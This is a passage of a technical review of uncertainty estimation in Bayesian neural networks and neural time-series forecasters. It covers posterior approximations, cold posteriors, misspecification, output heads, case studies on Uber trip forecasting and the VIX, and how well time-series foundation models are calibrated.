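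Approximations also differ in how uncertainty changes with network size. Among the image networks in the same study, epistemic uncertainty grew with network size under IVON and stayed roughly flat under dropout, while for another type of network, the vision transformer, it shrank. Each network has only one true posterior over its weights, so some of these trends must come from the approximations.

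The table gives computational requirements as multiples of one ordinary network's, mostly following Gillis and Trappenberg. T is the number of random draws and M the number of networks in an ensemble.

| Method | Training | Storage | One forecast | Practical for large networks? | Known failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | Up to tens of thousands of passes through the data per sample | T× | T× | No | Cost; poor results on corrupted inputs |
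| Stochastic-gradient sampling | Several times to dozens of times | T× | T× | Partly, on a few layers | Biased samples; sensitive to step size |
| Variational inference, factorised | 2× to 5×; about 1× with IVON | 2× | T× | Yes, with IVON | Ignores correlations between weights; covers one solution; averaging may add nothing |
| Laplace, last layer | 1×, plus a pass through the data | 1×, plus one matrix | 1× | Yes | Ignores doubt about the features; covers one solution; width depends on the prior |
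| Monte Carlo dropout | 1× | 1× | T× | Yes, if the network has dropout | Spread depends on dropout rate, network size and size of the output; need not shrink with data |
| Deep ensemble | M×, often 5× | M× | M× | Rarely | Misses much of the uncertainty from small samples; members can agree where there are no data |

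## What weight uncertainty leaves out

The five methods differ in how closely they approximate the posterior over weights, but even the exact posterior covers only uncertainty about which setting of the weights is best, assuming that some setting describes the world correctly. When no setting does, the model is misspecified, but its posterior still narrows as data accumulate, around the weights that come closest.

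### Confidence in the least bad weights

McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, explain this by writing the posterior as the solution to an optimisation problem. Of all distributions Q over the weights, the posterior is the one that minimises

−(1/n) Σᵢ ∫ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, w) dQ(w) + KL(Q ‖ p(w)) / n

This is the negative evidence lower bound from variational inference, divided by the number of observations n. As n grows, the penalty for moving away from the prior fades until only the first term, the average misfit, matters. That average is smallest when Q puts all its probability on the weights with the least misfit, so Q collapses onto them. Statisticians call these weights pseudo-true, but they need not be sensible. According to *Simulation-based Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2025), this measure of misfit is very sensitive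 to outliers, so a few faulty meter readings could shift the pseudo-true weights a long way.

Suppose a large smelter runs on a random half of all days, so that demand is either 4 gigawatts above its usual level or 4 below, plus noise with a standard deviation of 1 gigawatt. The operator's model has no input for the smelter and assumes that demand follows a single normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 gigawatt. The mean that fits best is the usual level. After 3,650 days, the posterior for the mean has a standard deviation of 0.017 gigawatts, and the 90% interval for tomorrow's demand runs from 1.6 gigawatts below the usual level to 1.6 above, but demand falls inside it on only about one day in a hundred. Another ten years of data would narrow the posterior further but barely change the interval.

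McLatchie and colleagues propose a different posterior, which scores the averaged forecast instead of averaging the scores of individual forecasts. In the smelter example, it would put about half its probability near +4 and half near −4, and keep it there however much data came in. If the model is right, this posterior narrows just as the ordinary one does. It is harder to compute because there is no simple rule for updating it when a new observation arrives.

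A simpler fix is to let the model learn its noise variance. The learned variance would be 17, and the 90% interval would widen to ±6.8, which contains the outcome on more than 99% of days. That forecast is too wide, and it gives the highest probability to a level that demand hardly ever takes, but it would not leave the operator short of reserve. Learning the noise variance, which any decent baseline already does, therefore removes much of the overconfidence that misspecification causes.

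A neural network's average forecast can fit almost any pattern, so misspecification is more likely to come from missing inputs, the assumed shape of the noise, or the assumption that every day follows the same rule. *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?* (2025) suggests that the full Bayesian predictive distribution may be poorly calibrated for networks flexible enough to fit their training data perfectly in many ways.

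### Cold posteriors

Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, reported that the exact Bayesian recipe was not even the best one to aim for. They sampled from

p_T(w | D) ∝ exp(−U(w)/T)

where U is the loss and T a temperature. A temperature of 1 gives the true posterior. A temperature of 0.1 gives a narrower, "cold" one, equivalent to counting every observation ten times and sharpening the prior to match.

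*How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (Wenzel et al., 2020) reports tests on a 20-layer classifier of small photographs and a network that sorts film reviews into positive and negative. At a temperature of 1, which corresponds to the standard Bayesian posterior, averaging the predictions of sampled networks did worse than using one ordinary network. The image classifier improved markedly below 0.1 and still beat the ordinary network at 0.0001, while the review network did best between about 0.01 and 0.2. Earlier papers had often used low temperatures without much comment, in one case because of a programming mistake.

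The sampler agreed with HMC on small networks with artificial data, which is evidence against the obvious explanation that the sampler caused the effect. Changing the batch size or the prior variance did not remove it. Wenzel and colleagues leaned towards the prior as the cause, because a network drawn at random from it gives high probability to the same few classes for every photograph, which does not reflect what anyone believes about photographs.

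In the long HMC runs of Izmailov and colleagues, by contrast, a temperature of 1 gave the best accuracy and log-likelihood on film reviews of all the temperatures they tried, from 0.03 to 10. They then reran Wenzel and colleagues' image code with and without data augmentation, which means training on randomly flipped and shifted copies of each picture. The table shows accuracy in percent for two ways of rescaling the signals between layers.

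| Training images | Rescaling | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With augmentation | Batch normalisation | 87.5 | 91.1 |
| With augmentation | Filter response normalisation | 85.5 | 89.6 |
| Without augmentation | Batch normalisation | 86.9 | 85.2 |
| Without augmentation | Filter response normalisation | 84.3 | 80.8 |

Cooling the posterior helped only when the training data were augmented. The altered copies may carry extra information that the likelihood does not count, which would leave the posterior too wide, and a low temperature would narrow it. There is still a practical case for cooling, since the best score in the table came from combining it with augmentation.

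Augmentation does not fully explain the cold posterior effect. Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026), in *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, cite 2022 work in which the effect persisted even when the Bayesian model treated augmentation properly. They also ran experiments without augmentation on three image datasets, with four families of prior and temperatures from 1 down to 0.0000001. The results depended heavily on how the posterior was approximated and hardly at all on the family of prior. Factorised variational inference did much better when cooled, while the effect of cooling on the Laplace approximation varied from case to case.

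Cheng and colleagues cite a recent finding that factorised methods can overestimate the predictive variance, which cooling offsets. In the two-weight example, the factorised error bar was too wide on the ordinary day, and test sets consist mostly of such days. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) adds that the effect appears only when the Bayesian model underfits.

The recommendation to tune the temperature on held-out data before working on priors is sensible, but a forecaster who follows it should include some heatwaves in that data. Otherwise the tuning will favor narrow intervals that suit ordinary days, and a temperature below 1 removes the extra width that weight uncertainty was supposed to add. Statisticians who study misspecified models have instead recommended temperatures above 1, so that the posterior narrows more slowly.

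### Why the best approximation did badly under shift

HMC did badly on corrupted images in experiments by Izmailov and colleagues, which is more awkward for forecasters. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Method | Ordinary images | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6 | 70.9 |
| Stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics | 89.3 | 78.8 |
| Ensemble of 50 | 88.5 | 77.0 |
| Factorised variational inference | 86.5 | 75.4 |
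| One ordinary network | 83.4 | 71.0 |

HMC lost its entire six-point advantage over an ordinary network when the images were corrupted. It was still slightly better than the ensemble at flagging unfamiliar images, scoring 0.881 against 0.853 on photographs of house numbers, where 1 is perfect, but a specialised detector scored 0.991.

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, traced the failure to weights that the training data never constrain. In a standard set of handwritten digits, the corner pixels are always black, with a value of zero, so the weights attached to them have no effect on the likelihood and their posterior is the same as their prior. Ordinary training with weight decay pushes these weights to zero, whereas HMC keeps drawing them at random from the prior, as it should. If noise then makes the corner pixels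 nonzero, the random weights affect the forecast.

Averaging over many draws does not cancel the disturbance. For example, suppose a hidden unit outputs its total input when that is positive and zero otherwise, and its other inputs sum to zero. If a dead pixel takes the value 3 and its weight follows a standard normal distribution, the unit's average output is 3/√(2π), or about 1.2. The same unit in the ordinary network outputs 0.

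The same thing happens whenever inputs always vary together. Suppose two temperature sensors always agreed during training. The data determine the sum of their weights but not the difference, which keeps its prior. In a linear model with a prior variance of 1 for each weight, a fault that puts the sensors 4 degrees apart adds a standard deviation of 2.8 gigawatts to the demand forecast. A wider forecast is arguably the right response to a situation absent from the training data. In a nonlinear network, however, the fault also shifts the centre of the forecast, and an operator would prefer a forecast that ignores the discrepancy.

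A temperature of 0.01 helped with some kinds of noise and hurt with others, so the overall gain was small. A prior that allows only very small weights in directions where the data don't vary worked better. Approximations that need less computation mostly avoid the problem because they fail to sample the weights in those directions from the prior, so their good results under shift come partly from their inaccuracy.

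### Disputes over the split

Estimators of epistemic uncertainty have several faults that limit its use as a warning to forecasters, and some of these arise in training. The gradient of the usual Gaussian loss with respect to the forecast is (μ − y)/σ², so for the same error, a day with a predicted variance of 100 produces a hundredth of the gradient of a day with a variance of 1. The network assigns a large σ² to days it fits badly early on and then learns little more from them, so it counts epistemic uncertainty as aleatoric. Gillis and Trappenberg describe reweighted losses that correct for this.

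One criticism of mutual information, the entropy-based measure of epistemic uncertainty, is that it can be small even when networks disagree widely. Suppose one network puts the chance of a demand spike at 30% and another at 70%. Their average is 50%, which has an entropy of 1 bit, and each network's own forecast has an entropy of 0.88 bits. The epistemic part is the difference, 0.12 bits, despite a disagreement of 40 percentage points. The low figure is defensible because knowing which network was right would still leave the outcome very uncertain. But mutual information is a poor measure of disagreement, and users often read it as one.

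Young goes further and shows that an ensemble's disagreement can vanish while the epistemic uncertainty stays the same. Young added noise to the hidden-bit example, so that the outcome at input 1 matched the bit 90% of the time. The true epistemic uncertainty there is 0.368 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), however many observations come from input 0. Young trained ensembles of eight networks on many simulated datasets, and their estimate of this uncertainty fell from 0.231 nats after 10 training steps to 0.00035 after 30,000. The networks had all learned the correct answer, that the chances are even, so their predictions barely differed. They would also pass any calibration check, because the chances are even for someone who has not seen the bit.

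This collapse occurs only when the ensemble is trained on many simulated datasets, which is not how most people build one. For networks trained on a single dataset, Young analyses a linear model with more weights than observations. The ensemble's variance is then (α/τ)² times the true posterior variance, where α is the spread of the random starting weights and τ is the spread of the prior. Doubling α therefore quadruples the ensemble's variance on the same data. Drawing the starting weights from the prior, much as Osband and colleagues do, removes this discrepancy, but it only helps if the prior is believable.

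Defenders of the split can reply that nobody means "reducible" so literally, and that epistemic uncertainty is whatever some data could remove in principle. Young accepts this definition but objects that software is not built on it. Programs that collect more of the same data when epistemic uncertainty is high rely on the literal meaning, as do tests that approve an estimator because its output shrinks as the dataset grows. The defenders do have some experimental support, since choosing data by the epistemic part worked better than choosing by the total in two of Depeweg and colleagues' three tests. The split seems useful for ranking inputs similar to the training data, but much less reliable for measuring uncertainty in gigawatts.

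### Evidential networks

Evidential deep learning tries to get both kinds of uncertainty from a single run of one network. For a choice among K classes, the network outputs non-negative evidence eₖ for each class k. This evidence defines a Dirichlet distribution over the class probabilities, with parameters αₖ = eₖ + W aₖ, where aₖ is the prior probability of class k and W is the strength of the prior. The forecast probability of class k is αₖ/S and the reported uncertainty is u = W/S, where S is the sum of the αₖ. The evidence is meant to work like a count of similar past cases, so that more cases give a larger S and a smaller u.

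In evidential deep learning, the usual training loss does not make S, the sum of the Dirichlet's parameters, grow with the number of times an input appears in the training data. *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) shows that this loss fits the Dirichlet to a Bayesian update in which each label counts as τ observations, with τ chosen by the modeller. For an input that recurs in the training data, the best parameters are the prior's plus τ times the observed class frequencies. If the prior's parameters sum to W, S is then W + τ, regardless of how often the input occurred.

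Suppose demand spikes on 90% of days of a certain kind, with W = 2, τ = 8 and equal prior probabilities. The network's ideal parameters are 8.2 for a spike and 1.8 for no spike. It therefore forecasts a spike with a probability of 82% and an uncertainty of 0.2, whether it was trained on a hundred such days or a hundred million. Critics had already pointed out that, in general, evidential uncertainty does not vanish with unlimited data. Liu and colleagues concede this, and also that the method replaces the posterior over weights with a single weight vector.

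They respond that u instead measures distributional uncertainty, their term for doubt about the class probabilities when the weights are fixed. Gillis and Trappenberg rate evidential and related networks medium to high at detecting unfamiliar inputs and medium for calibration, with about as much computation as one ordinary network. That makes u a reasonable way to flag unfamiliar inputs. But its size depends on τ, so it is not a sound basis for deciding how many gigawatts to reserve.

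### When the past lacks the coming regime

Weight uncertainty widens a forecast when the inputs are unfamiliar, but many regime changes happen while the inputs still look familiar. Suppose heat pumps spread through a region. A cold Thursday in January matches hundreds of training days in temperature, weekday and perhaps recent load, so the networks drawn from the posterior give similar forecasts. Together they forecast a rise of 2 gigawatts with a standard deviation of 2.16, as on the ordinary day in the first example. If heating now pushes the rise to 8 gigawatts, the chance of a rise that large under the forecast was about 1 in 370. Ten years of data from before the heat pumps would only narrow the posterior.

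A regime that occurs only rarely in the past data is nearly as hard to learn as one that never occurs. Suppose a share η of days comes from the regime, and each of those days gives a 90% reliable signal of how it works, as in Young's noisy example. Young's bound implies that at least a quarter of the initial epistemic uncertainty remains after n days if 0.64 × n × η is no more than 0.5. For a regime that occurs one day in a thousand, this condition holds for up to 781 days, or more than two years. If the regime never occurs, more history does not help, but a few months of data from a neighbouring region that already has heat pumps could resolve most of the uncertainty.

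The forecaster can also discount old data by multiplying each old day's log-likelihood by a number below 1, which is equivalent to using a warm posterior for the distant past and widens the forecast. Another option is to allow for a break explicitly. Giving a 5% chance to an unknown regime, with the same centre and a standard deviation of 8 gigawatts, raises the probability of the 8-gigawatt rise from 1 in 370 to about 1 in 70. The 5% must come from judgement or from a record of how often the series has broken before, because a posterior over the weights of a single fixed model does not include the chance that the model stops applying.

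A simple alternative is a single network, retrained every month on the last two years of data, with error bars based on its recent forecast errors. These error bars should start to widen within weeks of the heat pumps' arrival, whereas a posterior fitted to ten years of data would barely change.

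## Building uncertainty into time-series forecasters

A neural forecaster can react to a change such as the arrival of heat pumps if it receives recent data and outputs both a centre and a width for its forecast. Most neural forecasters consist of a window of recent history, a body that turns the window into a list of numbers called features, and an output head that turns the features into a forecast.

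### The window and the body

For the grid operator, the window might hold the last 28 daily peaks, along with tomorrow's weekday and temperature forecast. Sliding it one day at a time through ten years of data produces 3,622 training examples. If each window forecasts the next seven days instead of one, nearly every day's demand counts as an outcome seven times instead of once. A posterior that treats these repeats as separate observations will be too narrow, roughly as if the posterior temperature had been set to 1/7.

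Forecasters usually rescale the window, for example by subtracting its first value so that the network predicts a change instead of a level. This matters for Monte Carlo dropout because the spread of its predictions grows with the size of the predicted number, as Verdoja and Kyrki found.

The body can be recurrent, convolutional or a transformer. A recurrent network reads the window one day at a time and updates a running summary h by a rule such as h ← f(Wx + Uh), with the same weights W and U every day. The usual version, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), adds gates that control how much of the old summary to keep. Convolutional forecasters such as WaveNet and the temporal convolutional network (TCN) slide small filters along the window, with the inputs to each filter spaced further apart in each layer. With two inputs per filter and spacings of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 days, five layers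 cover 32 days. A transformer compares every part of the window with the others and learns which parts to weight most heavily.

The choice of network body mostly affects accuracy. The shape of the predictive distribution depends on the output head, which researchers can replace without changing the body.

### The output head

A Gaussian head outputs a mean μ and a variance σ² for each forecast. Training minimizes the negative log-likelihood that Kendall and Gal used for images, log σ + (y − μ)²/(2σ²), where y is the observed value. Each training step raises σ when the forecast error is larger than σ and lowers it when the error is smaller.

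As the previous section described, days with a large predicted variance barely influence the mean. Yang, Ji and colleagues (2026) call this the "rich-get-richer" effect in *Energy Score-Guided Neural Gaussian Mixture Model for Predictive Uncertainty Quantification*. A common fix, β-NLL, multiplies each day's loss by σ²ᵝ, which is treated as a constant when computing gradients. With β = 0.5, a day with a variance of 100 influences the mean a tenth as much as a day with a variance of 1 and the same error, instead of a hundredth as much.

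Gaussian tails are also very thin. A Student-t head adds a third output, the degrees of freedom, which sets how heavy the tails are. If y is Gaussian with variance σ²/ν and ν follows a Gamma distribution, averaging over ν gives a Student-t. A fall of five standard deviations has a probability of about 1 in 3.5 million under a Gaussian, and about 1 in 950 under a Student-t with four degrees of freedom and the same standard deviation. The Student-t describes share prices better.

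A mixture head outputs several normal distributions and a weight for each:

p(y | x) = Σₖ πₖ(x) N(y; μₖ(x), σₖ²(x))

Two components would be enough for the smelter example, one at +4 gigawatts and one at −4. Training can be unstable, though, because a component that fits well early on gets most of the updates, and the others may end up unused.

A quantile head assumes no particular shape for the predictive distribution. It outputs a value q for each of several probability levels τ, and training minimises the pinball loss, which is τ(y − q) when the outcome y is above q and (1 − τ)(q − y) when it is below. Raising q slightly reduces the expected loss in proportion to τ times the probability that y is above q, and increases it in proportion to (1 − τ) times the probability that y is below. These effects balance when y falls below q with probability τ, which is the definition of the τ-quantile.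 However, the head does not directly estimate quantiles at levels it was not trained on.

Adler, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, compared these heads on five time-series foundation models, which are large networks trained on huge collections of series so that they can be applied to new ones without further training. They trained Gaussian, Student-t, mixture and quantile heads on the body of each model and tested them on six datasets, from heart rates to crime counts. The Student-t, mixture and quantile heads were about equally well calibrated. The Gaussian heads were consistently worse, and their intervals were too wide. A plausible reason is that a normal distribution can only allow for occasional extreme values by widening everywhere.

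### Volatility that comes in bursts

Large moves in share prices tend to follow large moves, in either direction. This is volatility clustering, and it makes the size of tomorrow's move easier to forecast than its sign. The standard statistical model, GARCH, needs only three parameters to describe it:

σ²ₜ₊₁ = ω + a eₜ² + b σₜ²

Here eₜ is today's surprise. In *Foundation or Formula?*, Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026) simulated series with ω = 0.1, a = 0.1 and b = 0.85, which gives a long-run variance of 2. After a surprise of 5 on a day when the variance is 2, the next day's variance is 0.1 + 2.5 + 1.7 = 4.3, and the excess over 2 then halves about every two weeks. A neural network that forecasts volatility has to beat this formula.

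A network trained on squared error alone can't estimate how uncertain its forecasts are, because it has no output for the variance. Wong, Chan and Azizi (2024), in *Quantifying neural network uncertainty under volatility clustering*, combined an LSTM with a Student-t head and adapted the model to financial data. They added squared returns to the input window, as in GARCH, and gave each parameter of the distribution its own small network instead of one shared output layer. In their tests on Bitcoin and Chevron shares, the uncertainty estimates tracked the actual forecast errors only with the separate networks.

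Wong and colleagues count the random variance behind the Student-t as epistemic uncertainty. The label is doubtful, since the tails of share returns stay heavy however much data one collects. The benefit comes from the variance head, and a posterior over weights would do little by itself to capture volatility clustering. If the head has constant noise, so does every network drawn from the posterior, and there is no particular reason for the extra spread between them to follow bursts of market volatility. The posterior can add uncertainty about the variance head, which is useful when the training data contain only one or two crises.

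### Adding uncertainty about the weights

With any output head, the forecast is a mixture of the distributions from several draws of the weights. Averaging the quantiles from a quantile head instead discards the disagreement between draws. If one draw forecasts −2 and another 6, each with a standard deviation of 2, averaging their quantiles gives a forecast of 2 with a standard deviation of 2, while mixing their distributions gives the same mean with a standard deviation of about 4.5. Ebrahim and colleagues point out the same narrowing when they average the deciles of classical methods.

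Dropout needs extra care in a recurrent body. Ordinary dropout picks a fresh set of units to switch off at every time step, but a draw from the posterior is one set of weights, which the network uses on every day of the window. Gal and Ghahramani's recurrent version therefore draws one mask per forward pass and holds it across all time steps:

hₜ = f(W(xₜ ∘ z) + U(hₜ₋₁ ∘ z′))

The masks z and z′ contain zeros and ones, are redrawn for each pass, and stay the same for every t within it. Suppose one unit adds the same amount to the forecast on each of 28 days. With a held mask, it contributes on all 28 days or on none. If a new mask were drawn each day, it would contribute on a random subset of days, and most of the variation would cancel out. The held mask therefore makes the standard deviation of the 28-day total √28, or about 5.3, times as large.

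The same principle applies when a forecast runs many steps ahead. Suppose demand in a growing region changes each month by a fixed amount plus noise with a standard deviation of 2 gigawatts, and the network's uncertainty about the fixed amount has a standard deviation of 0.5 gigawatts. Over h months, the noise partly cancels, so it adds variance to the total change in proportion to h. An error in the fixed amount repeats every month, so it adds variance in proportion to h². The table shows the standard deviation of the total change.

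| Months ahead | Noise only | New weights drawn every month | One draw of weights for the whole path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 12 | 6.9 | 7.1 | 9.2 |
| 24 | 9.8 | 10.1 | 15.5 |

Weight uncertainty makes up 6% of the forecast variance one month ahead and 60% two years ahead, so a forecaster who only needs tomorrow's value may reasonably ignore it.

Many forecasters produce long forecasts by feeding their own output back into the input window. If they feed back only the median, the network treats it as an observation, and later forecasts leave out the uncertainty about it. In the example above, the standard deviation after 24 months would still be about 2.

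Adler and colleagues compared two better ways to extend a forecast, one that continues it separately from each quantile and one that samples many random paths. All the models that used their own output as input were overconfident at long range, but sampled paths were better calibrated than separate quantiles. Predicting more steps at a time also helped, and networks that produced the whole forecast in one pass tended to do better still, with much less computation.

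Paths sampled from one network carry the noise forward but all use the same weights, as in the "noise only" column. The last column requires drawing a set of weights before each path and keeping it fixed throughout.

### Uber's forecaster of 2017

Zhu and Laptev (2017), in *Deep and Confident Prediction for Time Series at Uber*, put dropout into a system that a company actually used. They forecast the number of completed trips per day in eight North American cities. Three years of data served for training, the next four months for validation and the last eight months for testing. The system works as follows:

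1. Take the logarithm of 28 days of trips and subtract the first day's value.
2. Pre-train an encoder and a decoder, each a two-layer LSTM. The encoder compresses the window into a short list of numbers, and the decoder has to construct the following days from that list.
3. Discard the decoder. Feed the encoder's list, along with external features such as holidays, into a prediction network with three layers, and train it to forecast the next day.
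4. To forecast, run the encoder and the prediction network a few hundred times with 5% dropout in every layer, holding the mask across time steps in the LSTM. Call the variance of the outputs η₁².
5. Run the network once without dropout on each day of the validation set, and call the average squared error η₂².
6. Use ŷ ± 1.96 √(η₁² + η₂²) as the 95% interval.

The model's average percentage error on the test data was 5.9%, against 9.2% for a plain LSTM, 12.5% for a random forest that adjusted the previous day's value for holidays, and 13.5% for simply repeating the previous day's value. Little of this gain can be credited to Bayesian methods, because the plain LSTM took in only the 28 days, without the holiday features, and lacked the pre-training.

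The table gives the share of test outcomes inside the 95% intervals.

| Source of the interval's width | Average of eight cities | Lowest city | Highest city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout in the prediction network only | 78.2% | 71.9% | 85.9% |
| Dropout in the encoder as well | 90.6% | 80.2% | 95.8% |
| Both, plus held-out errors | 95.2% | 90.5% | 99.2% |

The average is nearly perfect, but partly because cities above and below 95% offset each other. Eight months give about 240 forecasts per city, so the sampling error is around 1.4 percentage points. Chicago, at 90.5%, and Boston, at 99.2%, are both about three times that far from 95%.

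Zhu and Laptev seem to overstate what dropout in the encoder does when they say it captures misspecification, the possibility that test data come from a different population than the training data. Dropout in more layers widens the interval by making more of the weights uncertain, but it does not give the model information about a new regime.

The missing comparison is an interval built from the held-out errors alone, the simplest method available. Held-out errors already include every kind of mistake the network makes, so if conditions were stable they should give about 95% coverage without dropout, and adding dropout should give too much. Rough arithmetic, assuming normal errors, shows that this did not happen. Coverage of 90.6% from dropout implies a standard deviation about 85% of the true one, which leaves the held-out errors at only about half the true size. On their own they would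 have covered roughly 70% of outcomes. Either the validation months were easier to forecast than the test months, or tuning on them made the errors look small. Dropout therefore helped here, but partly by making up for a noise estimate that was too low.

Dropout allowed the width of the prediction intervals to vary from day to day, and the estimated uncertainty was much higher on New Year's Eve than on other holidays. Uber used the intervals to trigger alerts when one of its millions of internal metrics fell outside its interval. On 100 hand-labelled metrics, the system caught all 17 real anomalies, and 81% of its alerts were correct. Across all metrics, precision improved by 4% over Uber's earlier ad hoc method. Estimating the uncertainty took less than ten milliseconds per metric.

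### Three networks and the VIX

The VIX is an index of how much investors expect the American stock market to move over the next 30 days, calculated from option prices. Hortúa and Mora (2024), in *Forecasting VIX using Bayesian Deep Learning*, forecast it with a WaveNet, a TCN and a transformer from windows of 20 trading days. They trained on the first 2,000 of 2,500 daily values from August 2013 to July 2023, validated on the next 250 and tested on the last 250.

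They then made the last layer of each network Bayesian with three kinds of variational inference, starting with the plain reparameterisation trick. The second, Flipout, gives each example in a batch different random weights, which makes the gradients less noisy. The third, multiplicative normalising flows, multiplies the average weights by random factors from a flexible learned distribution, so it can represent correlations between weights that independent normal distributions cannot. The table gives the root-mean-square error on the test data, in rescaled units. A scaling factor below 1 means the intervals were too wide and had to be narrowed.

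| Body | Error, ordinary last layer | Error, reparameterisation | Error, Flipout | Error, normalising flows | Scaling factors of the three Bayesian versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaveNet | 0.200 | 0.513 | 0.419 | 0.415 | 0.73, 0.74, 0.88 |
| TCN | 0.189 | 0.458 | 0.423 | 0.384 | 0.86, 0.75, 0.88 |
| Transformer | 0.449 | 0.782 | 0.889 | 0.827 | 0.67, 0.70, 0.76 |

Even the best Bayesian version had about twice the error of the ordinary network for WaveNet and the TCN, and 1.7 times the error for the transformer. With only 2,000 days of training data, the penalty for moving away from the prior may have kept the last layer from fitting well. A last-layer Laplace approximation would have been an obvious alternative because it leaves the trained weights unchanged.

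All nine scaling factors were below 1, which indicates underconfidence, although neural networks are more often criticized for overconfidence. This may be because the training period included March 2020, when the index reached 82.7, while the test period, which began around August 2022, contained nothing similar. Intervals that allow for a crisis will look too wide in a quiet year. A test on 250 quiet days cannot establish whether they were wide enough for a crisis.

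Heavier-tailed priors raised the factors for the normalising-flow versions of the TCN and WaveNet to 0.98 and 0.99. This is interesting because Cheng and colleagues found that the family of prior made hardly any difference on images, but Hortúa and Mora also report different hidden layers for the two networks, and the test period was the same.

The study also reports results for about two dozen conventional methods. The best was a naive forecast that future values will be like past ones, ahead of exponential smoothing and automatic ARIMA, a standard family of linear models. The naive forecast's errors appear to be in index points and the networks' errors in rescaled units, so they cannot be compared to tell whether any of the networks, Bayesian or not, beats the naive forecast.

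### Probabilistic forecasters without a posterior

A forecaster can output a full distribution without any uncertainty about its weights. Yang and colleagues train a mixture head with a weighted sum of two losses, the negative log-likelihood and the energy score. For a forecast distribution F and an outcome y, the energy score is

E|z − y| − ½ E|z − z′|

where z and z′ are independent draws from F. The first term rewards distributions near the outcome, and the second rewards spread, which discourages the components from collapsing onto one another. An earlier network estimated both terms from random samples, whereas Yang and colleagues derive an exact formula for mixtures that takes far less computation.

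The energy score also helps with noisy days. As a component's standard deviation σ grows, the data's influence on its mean falls as 1/σ³ under the mixture likelihood but only as 1/σ under the energy score. Yang and colleagues report better accuracy and better uncertainty estimates than existing methods on synthetic and real benchmarks.

This network would probably handle the smelter well, since its output can have two peaks. In the heatwave, it would have only one set of weights and so would predict only one mixture. A Bayesian treatment, or more simply an ensemble of five such networks, would also show how much plausible mixtures differ, and each member would keep the better loss.

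### Foundation models and their coverage

Time-series foundation models are now the main competition for Bayesian neural networks. Google's latest, announced on 31 August in *TimesFM-3* (Jain and Sen, 2026), has 330 million parameters and was trained on more than a trillion time points. It outputs nine quantiles, from the 10th to the 90th percentile, for the whole forecast in a single pass, so it no longer feeds its own predictions back in as inputs. Amazon's current model has 120 million parameters, according to Hugging Face's *Chronos-2* page. Other 2026 releases include Toto 2.0 and TiRex-2, both cited in *Timestral* (2026).

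The announcement of TimesFM-3 ranks it first on three public benchmarks but gives no coverage figures. Ebrahim and colleagues compared its accuracy with that of classical methods on 7,200 simulated series that it could not have trained on. TimesFM-3's error was at most 1.31 times that of the best method in every scenario, while each classical method had at least 2.2 times the best method's error in at least one scenario. But automatic ARIMA was 21–24% more accurate than TimesFM-3 on seasonal data that matched ARIMA's assumptions, once it had at least four seasonal cycles to learn from.

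*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) is the broadest test of coverage, with 14 models, including the previous TimesFM, evaluated on 55 dataset configurations. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between a quantile's stated probability and the share of outcomes below it, so 0.05 means five percentage points. The pooled column combines all forecast steps, so errors at different steps can cancel.

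| Model | Form of output | Error, pooled | Error, each step separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moirai-Large | Mixture | 0.048 | 0.078 |
| TiRex | Quantiles | 0.050 | 0.080 |
| TabPFN-TS | Probabilities of intervals | 0.063 | 0.087 |
| Chronos-2 | Quantiles | 0.064 | 0.092 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | Quantiles | 0.074 | 0.101 |
| Chronos-T5-Base | Probabilities of intervals | 0.102 | 0.124 |
| Sundial | Sampled paths | 0.147 | 0.168 |

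Sundial's 80% intervals contained only 40% of outcomes. Good average calibration can also hide large errors on single datasets or certain kinds of day. On daily Seattle traffic, Chronos-2's 90% intervals contained 77% of outcomes, although a simple correction based on earlier forecasts raised this to 91%. When a small version of Moirai predicted pollution peaks, 27% of outcomes fell below its 10% quantile. The peaks usually matter most to people who act on such forecasts, and applying one correction to all days does not fix the forecasts of those peaks.

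In *Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models*, Michael, Symeonides and Trihinas (2026) tested models on hourly electricity data from Poland's national grid, a case close to the grid operator's. The models had not trained on this data. TiRex's 80% intervals were within four percentage points of 80% coverage in every set-up. Chronos-2 was 17 points off with five days of history but only 4 points off with 26 days. Sundial's intervals contained only about 35% of outcomes regardless of how much history it had.

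On traffic counts at a Romanian junction, TimesFM's coverage was nearly perfect ten seconds ahead but fell to about 7% for half-hour forecasts. The data cover only two hours, though, and the paper's test design allows only two half-hour forecasts. The test on the SPDR S&P 500 fund used much more data. Sundial's 80% intervals contained fewer than 30% of outcomes there, while TiRex and Chronos-2 performed best.

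Developers' own tests tend to give more favorable results. *t0* (2026), which introduces another foundation model, reports coverage within 1.4 percentage points of the stated probability at all eleven levels tested, but this is a pooled figure.

TimesFM-3's quantiles don't reach far enough into the tail to set the grid operator's reserve. The reserve is the level that demand exceeds one time in twenty, and the model's highest quantile is the level that demand exceeds one time in ten. *Volatility-Corrected Prediction Intervals* (2026) had to leave the models' own intervals out of its comparison at 95% because the widest interval their deciles give is 80%. Users who need to plan for rarer events have to assume a shape for the tail or build wider intervals from past errors.

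The benefit of a posterior over weights is less obvious for these models than for a small network. During pre-training, large forecast errors presumably followed short histories more often than long ones, so a foundation model can learn to output wide quantiles when the history is short. This resembles Bayesian averaging over the kinds of series that might have produced the window, even though the weights are fixed. TabPFN-TS, whose underlying network was trained on synthetic data to imitate Bayesian predictions, had only middling results in the table.

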